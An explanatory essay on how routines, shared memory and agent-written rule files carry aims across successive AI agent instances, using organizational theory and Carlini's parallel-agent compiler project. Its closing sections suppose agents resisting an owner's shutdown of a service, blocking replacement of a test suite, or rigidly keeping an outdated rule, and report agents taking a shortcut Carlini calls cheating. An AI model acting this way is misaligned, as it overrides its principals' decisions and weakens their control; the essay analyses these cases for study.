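# How organizational routines, shared memory and agent-written instructions can carry aims from one set of AI agents to the next

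## What are routines, shared memory and agent-written instructions?

Organizations keep procedures, records and habits that outlast the people who started them. Groups of AI agents, which are language models that can take actions as well as write text, seem similar in some ways. Each agent runs for a while and stops, and the next one starts from files that earlier agents left behind.

A software project from early 2026 is a simple example of this arrangement. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes how he set sixteen agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Carlini is a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, so a new session took over each of the sixteen places on the team about nine times a day. Agents started every session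 in a fresh container, a sealed-off computing environment, with no memory of the previous session.

The shared code folder and its full history of changes persisted between sessions, as did the READMEs and progress files that the agents kept up to date, and sometimes a running list of failed fixes. Every session started with the same prompt file, which Carlini had written. To claim a task, an agent put a small text file in a folder named current_tasks, which served as a lock. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. No agent coordinated the others, and they had no other way to communicate. By the time the team had produced 100,000 lines of code that could build a bootable Linux system, the instances that began the project had long since ended.

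An organizational routine is a recurrent pattern of action that several members of an organization carry out together, and also their shared capacity to repeat it. Taking a lock before starting work is a small example. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built a theory of the firm around routines in 1982. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, use the word more widely, for rules, procedures, conventions, technologies and the beliefs that support them. They describe routines as "capable of surviving considerable turnover in individual actors". A drawback of this wider usage is that it doesn't distinguish written rules from what people do, and written rules can survive for years while nobody follows them.

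Organizational memory consists of the people, routines, records, roles and tools in which an organization keeps lessons from its past. Levitt and March describe it in terms of recording, conserving and retrieving experience, and things go wrong at each step. Much experience goes unrecorded because recording it costs too much. Lessons leave with departing staff unless somebody passes them on. Members recall a routine they used last week more easily than one they last used years ago. Levitt and March observe that newcomers receive "the lessons, but not the history", so they learn a rule without learning about the event that prompted it.

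### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which is nearly the definition in Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. The model is a trained network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets and ordinary use does not change. It takes in text and produces text, including commands such as a request to open a file or run a test. Software around the model, called a harness, executes each command and adds the result to the model's next input, and the loop repeats.

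A model's context is the text available to it at a given moment, including its instructions, any notes it has loaded and the record of recent events. Context has a size limit, and Anthropic reports that models recall details less accurately as the context fills up. An instance is one run of an agent, with its own context. When the run ends, the context disappears and the model's weights are unchanged.

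So an instance can leave something to its successors only by changing something outside itself, usually text. Anthropic describes an agent playing the video game Pokémon that kept notes on how many steps it had spent training a creature and what level it was trying to reach. After a context reset, the agent read its notes and continued the training.

Persistent memory is a store that agents write to and later instances read. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) is about how an agent decides what to store before it knows what will matter. According to a Chinese account of that article, 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), Anthropic counts as agent memory only what an agent learns from experience and keeps across sessions. It excludes changes to the weights, what a model picks up within a single conversation, and compaction, in which an agent summarizes its older exchanges so that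 it can continue in a new context. These exclusions are useful because all three can look like learning to an outside observer.

### Reading and writing

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, puts the cycle into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$, such as a user's message or the output of a tool. The read operation $R$ retrieves whatever in the memory $M_t$ seems relevant to that input. The model $\pi$, with weights $\theta$, turns the input, the retrieved text and the current goals $g_t$ into an action $a_t$. The write operation $U$ then revises the memory based on the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the environment and any score $r_t$. It can add, summarize, merge or delete entries. Anthropic's *Memory tool* is a commercial version of this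 loop. The agent checks a memory directory before it starts a task, and creates, updates or deletes files there as it works.

Du stresses that the two equations depend on each other. An agent's decisions determine what goes into the memory, and the memory shapes later decisions, so one bad entry can do damage for many steps. With a single agent, this is a reliability problem, but when several agents share a memory, it also lets them influence one another, because one agent can retrieve what another wrote.

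The notation also lists goals separately from memory, but a folder of notes usually mixes the two. For example, the line "next: get the kernel to boot" in a progress file records the state of the work and also serves as an instruction to continue it. An instance that loads the file receives a goal through $M$, even if its own $g$ was only "help with this project".

### Where text outlives an instance

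Rule files are the most visible place to find agent-written instructions. A rule file is a document of standing instructions that an agent loads at the start of its work. People write some of these files, agents write others, and both have contributed to many. In software projects the usual names are AGENTS.md, an open format, and CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code uses. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active projects on the code-hosting site GitHub had at least one of these two files, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular.

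Agents helped write a good part of this text. Of 106,279 recorded changes to the files, 24.5% were marked as involving a coding agent. This figure is rough because some tools leave no mark, and a mark does not show which words the agent wrote. Zarzycki also found that 74.0% of the directives gave no reason, and that only 10.8% of the projects cited an incident or other evidence for any of their rules. An agent that starts work in such a project is in much the same position as Levitt and March's newcomer.

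Memory stores hold the notes that agents write on their own initiative. Claude Code keeps these notes beside the rule file. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, into the context at the start of every session. The agent opens the more detailed files when it judges that it needs them. A note can therefore stay on disk for months without entering any instance's context.

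Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stores that several agents can work on at once, with a log of which agent and session each entry came from. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) adds "dreaming", a scheduled process that goes through past sessions and stores, extracts patterns and rewrites the memory. Customers can choose to review the changes before they take effect. The patterns can include "workflows that agents converge on". If dreaming works as described, a habit that several agents happened to share becomes a written note that later agents start from. The source is a product announcement and doesn't measure how often this happens.

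Text also outlives the instances that wrote it in less obvious places. A codebase is one, since later agents have to build on the structure they find. Handover notes are another. Anthropic describes sub-agents that explore a question at length and pass back a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That summary is all that remains of their work in the lead agent's context. Agents can also post in message channels that other agents read, as they did on several shared boards in 2026.

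Routines, shared memory and agent-written instructions are all carriers. A carrier is anything that preserves a pattern of behaviour from one set of members to the next. It need not be text; people, model weights and tools are carriers too. For example, late in the compiler project, Carlini added automatic checks to stop new code from breaking old code. These checks constrained every later session, whether or not the agent in it had read about them.

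### Three kinds of replacement

"The members have changed" can mean quite different things, depending on what went and what remained.

| Replacement | What goes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| A person leaves | Whatever that person knew and never wrote down or taught | Colleagues, records, roles, tools |
| An instance ends | Its context | Model weights, files, tools |
| The underlying model changes, through a swap or retraining | The old weights, wholly or in part | Files, tools, the people in charge |

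Replacing AI instances is less like staff turnover than it first appears, because a new instance usually runs the same model as the last one, whereas a new employee brings different habits and training. Complete replacement, after which no original members remain, is a hard test for a custom in a human group but an easy one for instances of the same model, because the weights stay the same and may be producing the custom by themselves.

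Carlini reports that when the agents in the compiler project reached the Linux kernel, every one of them ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. They all had the same model, prompt and task, which is enough to explain this without appealing to shared memory.

The underlying model remains when an instance ends and can carry aims to the next one. Changing the model removes that carrier, and the files and harness may then no longer suit the new model. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added context resets to the harness. The company presents this as an example of an assumption that can become outdated as models improve. A workaround for one model's habit can remain after that model is replaced. The change may also be partial, since a lead agent can hand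 parts of a job to agents that run on different models but share one file system.

The question for any such group is which parts of its conduct stay the same after each kind of replacement, and what keeps them the same.

### Text, behaviour and aim

"It persisted" is also ambiguous. A text persists if a later member could still open it, and behaviour persists if later members act as the earlier ones did. It takes more for an aim to persist, because an aim is a disposition to bring about a result, trying other means when one is blocked. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way when the occasion arises, whether or not it is showing now.

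Agents do not reliably follow written instructions. Anthropic, which sells coding agents, describes rule files as context that the model tries to follow, with no guarantee of strict compliance, and warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between conflicting rules. For anything that must happen every time, it recommends a hook, a command that the software runs whatever the model decides. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested two coding agents on three software projects and found that a real rule file could change what an agent did, but never turned a narrow failure into a success.

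Du reports a seemingly opposite result. On a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, agents with an active memory completed over 80% of the tasks, but only roughly 45% when a long context replaced the memory. I think the two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. The linked tasks depended on what had happened in earlier sessions, while an agent in a software project can often work out the conventions from the code. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* leaves open whether a file would help if it contained a fact that the agent could not infer. The fact that a rule file is still in place is therefore poor evidence that any agent's behavior depends on it.

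When one route to a bootable system was blocked, the compiler team's agents took another, which fits the definition of an aim. To start up on ordinary PC processors, Linux needs a piece of old-style 16-bit code of at most 32 kilobytes, and the team's compiler could not get its version below 60. The agents called GCC, an established compiler, for that one phase, which Carlini calls cheating. An emergent aim is one that a group shows and that no designer or principal gave it. This aim was not emergent, because it was Carlini's own and every session read it afresh from his prompt. The agents' habit of taking locks is harder to classify, because nobody removed the current_tasks folder to see whether they would find some other way to divide the work.

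## How can a routine outlast the people who made it?

A firm can replace its whole staff over twenty years and still handle orders in much the same way. Nelson and Winter offered an explanation in their 1982 theory of the firm, and most later writers on routines either start from it or dispute it.

### Memory, truce and inheritance

Nelson and Winter held that a firm keeps its know-how by using it. Individual members hold much of the knowledge, but a list of what each one knows would leave out how the pieces connect. Suppose a clerk approves an order when a certain form arrives, the approval prompts the warehouse to pack the order, and the packing slip prompts the accounts office to send an invoice. Each step does some work and also signals somebody else to start. Nelson and Winter called this an "extremely detailed and specific communication system" (quoted in Stoelhorst and Huizing, 2008,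 *The Firm as a Darwin Machine*). As long as orders keep coming, the members keep practising their responses to one another's signals. A newcomer in the warehouse can learn the job largely because the clerk keeps sending approvals and the accounts office keeps expecting slips.

People can know what to do and still not do it. Nelson and Winter therefore describe a working routine as a truce between members whose interests conflict. Everyone performs up to their usual standard, which may differ from the official one. The truce is holding when members "are rarely surprised at each other's behavior". To adopt a new routine, members must settle again who bears the burdens and who gets the benefits, so they have a reason to keep the old one even when they think little of it.

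Nelson and Winter compared routines to genes because their theory was meant to explain how whole industries change. Evolution needs variation, selection, and something that stays the same long enough to be selected. In their theory, routines provide the continuity, and competition for scarce resources provides the selection. Variation comes from "search", the higher-level routines a firm uses to look for ways to modify its ordinary ones.

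### Routines as dispositions

Nelson and Winter used "routine" both for what a firm regularly does and for whatever makes it do so. In *The Concept of a Routine*, Hodgson (2004) argues that the word should mean only the second. He points out that Nelson and Winter had compared a routine to a computer program, which is different from its output.

Hodgson's main example is a firm where everybody works from nine to five. Its routines persist overnight as a capacity, because the same people are disposed to work together again when the usual cues arrive. If routines were behaviour, they would cease to exist at five o'clock and reappear the next morning. Hodgson therefore defines a routine as an organizational disposition to produce conditional patterns of behaviour in a group, through a sequence of responses to cues.

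Because a routine is conditional, its results can change while the routine stays the same. A firm that always adds 20% to its unit costs has a stable pricing routine, but its prices will change when its costs do, and an observer who saw only the prices might conclude that it had no routine. It is also hard to tell whether a routine has survived a long period of disuse. If nobody has used an evacuation procedure for two years, somebody would have to ring the alarm to find out whether people still follow it.

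According to Hodgson, a routine lasts because individual habits trigger one another, and because rules, tools and surroundings supply the cues. When someone leaves, the replacement has to learn the missing habits, but meets the same cues every day. Hodgson retells Elting Morison's story about a time-and-motion expert who studied film of motorized artillery crews in the Second World War and could not explain why they paused for three seconds before firing. An old soldier recognized the pause from the days when horses pulled the guns and somebody had to hold them just before the shot. This single anecdote leaves open whether the pause had acquired some other use, but it illustrates how a habit can be passed on after its original reason has disappeared.

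### What is copied, and what selects it?

In biology, genes code for a body, and the environment acts on that body. Stoelhorst and Huizing object that Nelson and Winter's theory treats the routine as both the stored code and the behaviour that the market rewards, so the theory doesn't specify what a firm has stored or where. They also object to explaining changes in routines by higher-level routines, because those need explaining too and because this leaves out the initiative of individual people.

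How routines are copied is just as unclear. Hodgson reports that Winter himself wrote in 1990 that researchers had paid little attention to how "whatever-it-is-called" is transmitted, and that the gene analogy needed a convincing answer to that question. Routines do move between firms, typically through a mix of written instructions, personal example and staff who change jobs. Hodgson suspects that imitation is harder for organizations than for people, because humans have had millions of years to evolve a sense of which parts of another person's action matter, while complex organizations are very recent.

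Felin and Foss (2004), in *Organizational Routines*, see a more basic problem. Nelson and Winter began with individual skills, which a learner can pick up through something like apprenticeship, and then treated a firm's routines as the equivalent of skills. Felin and Foss call this step metaphorical and say it gives no theory of how individual actions add up to a routine. They accept that routines exist, but want explanations to begin with individuals, who differ from one another and have reasons for what they do. Hodgson's idea of interlocking habits partly meets this demand, although he concedes that the general understanding of how routines replicate is limited and that progress depends on case studies.

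Markets mostly select whole firms, not individual routines. Hodgson calls the firm an "interactor", a term from the philosophy of biology for a thing that interacts with its environment as a unit, and describes it as a vehicle for the routines inside it. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman hold that organizations have little capacity to change their own routines, so routines mainly persist or disappear along with their organizations. If they are right, a clumsy filing system can last for decades inside a firm that makes excellent engines, and a routine's age is weak evidence that it does any good.

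### A card game for two players

*Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (Cohen and Bacdayan, 1994) reports a laboratory experiment on where routines are stored. The researchers had pairs of people play a card game they had designed, in which the two players cooperate to get the cards from a given starting layout to a required final one. On each turn, a player can pass or exchange the card in hand with a card in one of four positions. One of these is the target position, where the "colourkeeper" can exchange a card only for one of the same colour, and the "numberkeeper" only for one of the same number.

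The experimenters encouraged players to finish the game and to play it efficiently. In a later study using the same game, *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts*, Egidi and Narduzzo also barred players from talking. One dataset from the game covers 32 pairs over a 40-round tournament.

Cohen and Bacdayan report that their pairs of players developed interlocked patterns of play that had the main characteristics of organizational routines. Routines make a group fast and reliable, but they sometimes do serious harm when people apply a practised sequence to a situation it doesn't suit. Cohen and Bacdayan argue from the players' behaviour that each player stored their own part in procedural memory, which is memory for how to do things, such as riding a bicycle. Procedural memory is fairly automatic and hard to put into words. It decays slowly and transfers poorly to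 new circumstances.

If this is right, a player who leaves takes away half of the routine and could not write all of it down for a successor. But the remaining player still makes the moves that used to prompt the departed player's moves, and a newcomer can learn from those.

Egidi (1994), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the experiment with many pairs. His players explored only a limited part of the possible rules, and each settled on a small personal set of "if this, then do that" rules. Some conditions concerned the cards and others the partner's last move. No player knew everything a supervisor would need to plan the best play, yet each pair's procedures looked designed. This result fits Felin and Foss's view, because the collective pattern is built from individual rules. It also supports Nelson and Winter's point that the pattern is more than any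 one member knows. The game reveals little about the truce, since the two players share a goal and have few interests to reconcile.

### How organizations keep good and bad lessons

Firms also store lessons outside people's heads. Levitt and March list documents, accounts, rule books, the physical layout of an organization, professional standards, and the stories that colleagues tell. Craft-based organizations rely more on tacit knowledge, and bureaucracies more on formal rules. Organizations deliberately leave some experience out of the record, as when an official grants an exception but declares that it sets no precedent, so the rule stays the same. Subgroups may also preserve their own version of the past, which has little effect until the dominant coalition weakens and people start to act on it.

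Organizations can often pass lessons on easily. Levitt and March give the example of the police, where most recruits come to act and think like other officers, even when this differs substantially from what drew them to the career. The process breaks down when there are too many newcomers for existing members to teach, when recruits belong to a profession with strong norms of its own, or when an organization tries to control people across great distances.

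People retrieve a routine more easily when they are organizationally close to it, acting through the regular channels responsible for it. Computers make retrieval more reliable. Levitt and March see a drawback as well as a benefit in this, because unreliable retrieval used to lead people into accidental experiments, some of which taught them something.

None of this favours good lessons over bad ones. Suppose a team has used the same method for years and can write a report in 40 minutes. A new method would take 30 minutes after some practice, but the first attempts take 55. The team compares 55 with 40, returns to the old method and gets even better at it. Levitt and March call this a competency trap, and cite the standard typewriter keyboard as a familiar example. A team is more likely to escape if the new method is far better or if the team improves at it quickly, but more likely to get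 stuck if it is quick to choose between methods.

Superstitious learning is a different failure, in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about what caused the outcome. When a firm succeeds whatever it does, people credit the routines in use, and early, fairly arbitrary choices become fixed policy. A firm that fails whatever it does keeps changing its routines without finding one that works. A favoured policy may also survive bad results, because its advocates tend to conclude that nobody pursued it vigorously enough.

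### March's model of a code and its members

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) simulated an organization whose members learn from a shared code while the code changes in response to them. The code represents the organization's received beliefs, of the kind firms store in procedures, norms and rules. Reality in the model consists of 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1. Fifty individuals start with random beliefs about each fact, where 0 means no view, and the code starts at 0 for every fact.

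Two things happen in each period. Where the code has a view and an individual disagrees, the individual adopts the code's view with probability $p_1$, the rate of socialization. Meanwhile the simulation picks out the individuals who are right about more facts than the code is. If most of this superior group disagree with the code on some fact, the code changes to their view with probability

$$1-(1-p_2)^k$$

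where $p_2$ is the code's learning rate and $k$ is the number in the group who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. With $p_2 = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, for example, the chance of a change is 87.5%.

In the model, individuals can't observe reality directly and learn from each other only through the code. If membership is fixed, everyone ends up with the same beliefs as the code, including some false ones. Across 80 runs at each setting, the final code was most accurate when it changed quickly and individuals learned from it slowly. Individuals gain by adopting the code's beliefs, which are usually better than their own, but the code can improve only by learning from people who still disagree with it.

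March then let each member leave with probability $p_3$ in every period and be replaced by a recruit with random beliefs. Turnover lowered the average knowledge of individuals. When members were socialized slowly, it also made the code worse after 20 periods, but when they were socialized quickly, a moderate amount of turnover made the code better. Recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they were valuable because their beliefs were different. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends March's simulation, also finds that a low level of turnover helps and offsets the harm from rapid socialization.

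Turnover mattered most when reality changed. March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing in every period. With no turnover, the code became more accurate for a while and then fell to chance, because once everybody agreed there was no source of correction. With 10% turnover per period, it stayed moderately accurate. March notes that this benefit would shrink considerably if recruits' beliefs already resembled the code. Replacing one AI instance with another that runs the same model and loads the same files comes close to that case.

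The model identifies the superior individuals by comparing their beliefs with reality, which no real organization can do. A firm that instead promotes the ideas of whoever happened to be in charge during a good year would add superstitious learning to its code.

### Turnover with and without a written record

In March's model the code cannot get lost, so the simulation doesn't test whether a rule survives. A simpler calculation can show how many members would hold a given rule at any time. Suppose that a share $q$ of the members leaves in each period and that newcomers arrive without the rule. Everyone who lacks it, including longer-serving members, then adopts it from a written record with probability $p$. If $s_t$ is the share holding the rule at the end of period $t$, then

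$$s_{t+1} = (1-q)s_t + p\,[1-(1-q)s_t]$$

The first term counts the holders who stayed, and the second counts the new adopters. The share settles where it no longer changes from one period to the next:

$$s^* = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-q)}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, the share of members using the rule is 0.5/0.55, or 91%. With $p = 0.1$ and the same turnover, it is 0.1/0.19, or 53%. Even if only one in ten of those who lack the rule adopt it from the record, about half the members can still be using it, because people who adopt it tend to stay for a while.

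Now suppose there is no record and only members who hold the rule can teach it. Let the chance of adoption be $p$ times the share of members who still hold the rule after the departures. The rule survives only if $p$ is greater than $q/(1-q)$.

| $p$ | $q$ | Steady share with a record | Steady share with living teachers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 91% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 77% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 53% | 0% |
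| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0% |

The written record adds little when turnover is low and learners are willing. It matters much more when turnover rises, because members who leave can no longer teach the routine, while the text remains. This fits Levitt and March's observation that routines get lost when many newcomers arrive.

The difference is largest when everyone leaves at once. With living teachers only, the share falls to zero and stays there, whereas with a record it falls to $p$ and then recovers if turnover returns to its earlier rate. For $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, the share is 50% in the period of the replacement, 73% in the next and 83% in the one after. For $p = 0.1$ and the same $q$, it starts at 10% and reaches only 46% by the tenth period.

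The calculation assumes that holders never forget the rule and that the record never goes out of date. $p$ also combines finding the text, understanding it and being willing to act on it. The card players could not put much of their routine into words, so for a routine like theirs, a written record alone might give a very low $p$.

AI instances correspond to the last row of the table. In the compiler project, each session began without the context of the one before, so $q$ was 1 for anything an agent held only in its context. The steady share is then $p$. If half of all new sessions load a rule and follow it, half will follow it after ten sessions or after a thousand. The formula also assumes that newcomers arrive without the rule. A model may already have the habit from its training, in which case more sessions would show the behaviour than the record could account for.

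## When does an inherited procedure carry an aim?

A procedure can pass from one set of members to the next without carrying an aim. The artillery crews in Morison's story paused for three seconds before firing, a habit left over from when they had horses to steady. If an officer had ordered them to drop the pause, nobody would have looked for another way to steady the horses, because the crews no longer had any.

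An aim involves varying the means, so repetition alone can't show one. An observer has to name a result that the procedure might serve, then watch what members do when following the procedure no longer produces that result.

### Three tests

Nurses count the swabs before the surgeon closes the wound. The obvious aim is to leave no swab inside the patient.

The blocked-route test is whether members find new means when the usual one fails. Suppose someone throws away a bag of used swabs before the count, and the staff X-ray the patient instead. This is good evidence of an aim unless the hospital's manual lists an X-ray as the fallback, in which case the staff may just be following the manual. The test works best with a failure for which the record lists no fallback.

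The repair test is whether members resist or undo changes that would defeat the result. People defend procedures for many reasons, including the truce over who does what, so the most useful change is one that leaves the procedure intact but ruins its effect. If a supplier starts packing swabs in bundles of nine or eleven instead of ten, nurses who care only about the procedure will go on counting bundles, while nurses who have the aim will count single swabs or send the packs back. Nurses who have the aim might also accept a scanner that makes counting unnecessary.

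The new-case test is whether newcomers apply the procedure to cases the record never mentioned. For example, a nurse who joined after the protocol's writers had left might start counting the detachable tips of a new drill. A nurse who also counted the bandages on the patient's arm would be extending the habit without the aim.

A system can pass one test and fail another. A thermostat, for example, brings the temperature back up after someone opens a window but does nothing about a broken boiler. Any of the tests can provide evidence about inheritance only if the people who pass it arrived after the founders left.

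### Goals made of constraints

Procedures often come with no statement of what they are for. In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), Herbert Simon argued that an action must meet many requirements before an organization will accept it, and that the choice of which one to call the goal is largely arbitrary. He thought it often made more sense to treat the whole set of requirements as the goal than to look for a single one.

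He illustrated this with the problem of choosing a diet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dollar's worth of beans supplies 20 grams of protein and 300 calories, and a dollar's worth of bread supplies 10 grams and 600 calories. A thrifty shopper wants the cheapest diet with at least 60 grams of protein and 1,800 calories. If $x$ is the number of dollars spent on beans and $y$ the number spent on bread, the problem is

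$$\min\; x+y \quad \text{subject to} \quad 20x+10y \ge 60, \quad 300x+600y \ge 1800$$

The thrifty shopper spends two dollars on each food. An athlete who wants as much protein as possible for at most four dollars, with the same minimum of 1,800 calories, does the same. Cost is the thrifty shopper's goal but only a constraint for the athlete, yet they buy the same food. Their purchases differ only when conditions change. If the price of beans halves, the thrifty shopper spends three dollars, while the athlete still spends four and gets 160 grams of protein.

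Simon did allow that some constraints are more like goals than others, particularly those that guide the search for options rather than those used to check an option already found. He also separated goals, which are premises in a decision, from motives, which lead a person to accept those premises. A buyer can therefore apply the company's cost limits while caring only about a salary. Simonsen's *Simon, Administrative Behavior* explains that goals and moral or legal constraints both enter a decision as "value premises". For a park foreman, these include standards of appearance and cleanliness, while budgets and work methods are facts. TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of* describes profit as a constraint that firms try to meet rather than a quantity they maximize. *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019) quotes his definition of an organization as a pattern that supplies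 its members with assumptions, goals and attitudes. On this view, newcomers can take on a goal by learning what their role permits, even if nobody tells them the goal.

The same can happen with a rule file. Imagine that the agents maintaining an online shop load a file with four rules:

- Release nothing on a Friday.
- Keep the old payment system until the new one has run for a week without errors.
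- Reject any change that slows the checkout page.
- Leave at least two servers taking orders during repairs.

Each of these four lines prevents one problem that could stop customers from buying things, but none includes the goal that customers should always be able to buy. Agents that follow all four will often act as if someone had given them that goal, yet a reviewer who searched the file for stated goals would find none.

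The rules also fit a different goal, sparing the staff emergency calls at night. A new case could distinguish the two goals. If the shop silently started rejecting foreign cards, sales would fall but the staff would get no calls, so only agents with the sales goal would have a reason to act.

*Ends and Means in Planning*, by the political scientist Edward Banfield, makes a similar point about constraints with the example of a man who burned down his house to get rid of the rats. He got what he was seeking, but an end also includes things a person is not seeking but would not sacrifice.

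Mohr (1973), in *The Concept of Organizational Goal*, reviewed attempts by Simon and others to do without a concept of goals and found them unconvincing in important respects. The online shop shows one difficulty, since an agent that does nothing breaks none of the four rules. Something else, such as an assigned task, has to get it to act. Constraints can drive action by themselves only if at least one takes work to keep satisfied, such as a rule that the shelves must stay full.

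### When the rule becomes the end

In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the sociologist Robert Merton described how a means can turn into an end. A bureaucracy needs its officials to behave predictably, so it presses them to follow the rules strictly and rewards them with pensions and promotion by seniority. Officials gradually come to treat the rules as absolute and stop connecting them with any purpose. When a case arises that the rule-makers did not foresee, the strictness that usually makes the office efficient makes it fail. Merton called this the displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". Two years earlier, in *Social Structure and Anomie*, he had described groups in which activities in general become ends in themselves and members forget the original purposes.

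His example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who had piloted Admiral Richard Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Officials ruled that he could not become an American citizen because he had not lived in the United States for five continuous years. He had left the country to go to Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition, on a ship that flew the American flag.

These officials applied the rule to a situation it did not mention, but whether they pass the new-case test depends on the result in question. If the result is admitting people with a real attachment to the country, they failed. If it is compliance itself, they passed, and we would also expect them to resist attempts to relax the rule. A displaced goal therefore differs from an empty habit like the gunners' pause, because officials who treat compliance as an end still have an aim, although it is no longer the one the rule was written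 to serve.

AI agents have no pensions, but they could end up in a similar position because, as Zarzycki found, rule files mostly leave out the reasons for their directives. Suppose an agent inherits the line "never edit the billing folder", which somebody wrote because of an audit that ended last year. The agent can't tell from the line that its purpose is gone, so the safest course may be to treat it as absolute.

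### The foundation that outlived polio

President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to lead the fight against polio. The Columbia University researcher David Sills studied its volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957), and Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* connects his book with the question of what happens to volunteers' energy once they have done their job. The Salk vaccine had proved effective in 1955, but the foundation did not announce its new programme until July 1958, too late for Sills to include it.

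The foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, had anticipated the problem. According to Baghdady and Maddock's *Marching to a Different Mission* (2008), in 1951 he compared himself to the head of General Motors, about to see his car declared obsolete. He recruited Melvin Glasser to be "in charge of worrying" about the future. Glasser commissioned surveys of the public and the foundation's volunteers, then drew up 28 criteria for judging a new cause. One essential criterion was that the problem should threaten people in every region and social class, which would suit the foundation's method of collecting small gifts from millions of donors.

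The criteria for a new cause work like one of Simon's sets of constraints. Geriatrics was a huge public health concern, but O'Connor thought it would not interest the local chapters and offered no clear path for research. *Defining preventable birth defects* (Dron, 2025) quotes a 1954 letter in which Glasser told O'Connor that contributions often rested on "fantasy hope", so a new cause needed at least a slight promise that research could someday greatly reduce the problem. The leaders chose arthritis and birth defects and continued the work on polio. A group that cared only about the size of a health problem would have had less reason to reject a cause for being hard to raise money for.

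The foundation's original goal of defeating polio can't explain its move into other diseases. But it clearly passes the blocked-route test for another result, keeping its volunteers, fundraising and research at work. When polio stopped attracting support, the foundation's leaders looked for another cause that would.

It also passes the repair test. Baghdady and Maddock report that donations kept falling for ten years after the vaccine's success, and by 1959 chapters in half of the states were insolvent. O'Connor ended financial aid for polio patients in 1960, despite promising to continue it. Headquarters merged chapters to cut costs, and the foundation gave up its arthritis programme in 1964. After it narrowed its mission to birth defects, donations rose in 1965 for the first time in a decade. The leaders were willing to drop particular programmes to keep the organization going. They also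 felt an obligation to medical research, so they probably cared about more than survival.

The new-case test gives a weaker result. Virginia Apgar, an anesthesiologist whom O'Connor hired to lead the work on birth defects, took the foundation's style of public education into a field its founders had not planned for. Dron describes how the foundation chose poster children with spina bifida, much as it had once chosen children with polio. But O'Connor, who had led the foundation since 1938, was still in charge after it outlived its purpose, and a few named people had deliberately chosen the new direction. The case therefore doesn't show that an aim can survive complete replacement.

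### Three notes to an agent

Suppose an agent loads one of three notes left by earlier instances. The first is "run the linter before committing". A linter is a program that checks code for likely mistakes, and committing saves changes to the project's history. The second is "never let the test suite be switched off". A test suite is a collection of automatic checks on whether the software works. The third is "keep this service running, whatever the task", where the service is a program that has to be available all the time. The table gives a situation for each test.

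| Note | Blocked route | Change to repair | New case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the linter | The linter will not start | Somebody has set it to ignore every error | Some files are in a language it cannot read |
| Protect the test suite | The machine that runs the tests is down | Somebody has marked every test "skip" | A new feature has no tests |
| Keep the service running | A restart fails | The service is on but answers every request with an error | An agent fixing a typo learns that the hosting contract is about to lapse |

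The linter note prescribes an action but leaves out the intended result. An agent that only follows its wording will run the disabled linter, see no errors and save the changes. An agent that restores the settings or checks the unreadable files some other way passes, but its aim of clean code may have come from the model's training, and the note may have been only a reminder.

The test-suite note is a constraint that can take work to satisfy, because the word "let" gives an agent a reason to restore the tests when somebody else switches them off. But a suite in which every test is marked "skip" is still technically switched on. An agent that accepts such a suite follows the note's wording but has lost sight of its purpose, much like Merton's officials. The same is true of an agent that refuses to let the project's owner replace the suite with a better one.

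The service note names a result and leaves the means open, and "whatever the task" extends it to agents with unrelated jobs. An agent that takes the line seriously will probably pass all three tests. It may also resist if the owner wants to shut the service down, because the note makes no exception for that. This note is the most likely of the three to carry an aim, though an agent could still ignore it.

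### Are the agents only following text?

On a deflationary reading, a hundred instances that restart the same service have no joint aim, just as a hundred drivers who stop at the same sign have none. Each instance starts, reads an instruction, follows it and ends. Felin and Foss's demand for explanations that begin with individuals is consistent with this reading.

The deflationary reading may correctly describe how the service note works, but it doesn't rule out an aim. The note specifies a result, so an agent that follows it well will try other means when one fails, which is enough to meet the definition of an aim. Experiments are needed to measure how readily agents adopt a goal they find in their context.

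The reading is harder to apply to the online shop, where no line states the result. Suppose foreign cards do start to fail. One agent notices the errors and leaves a note. Another, working on something else, sends those customers to the old payment system, and a third adds an alarm. None of the four rules required any of this, and no single agent did the whole job. An observer would not have predicted this from the rules alone, but would have predicted the outcome, though not the steps, by assuming that the group aimed to keep the shop selling.

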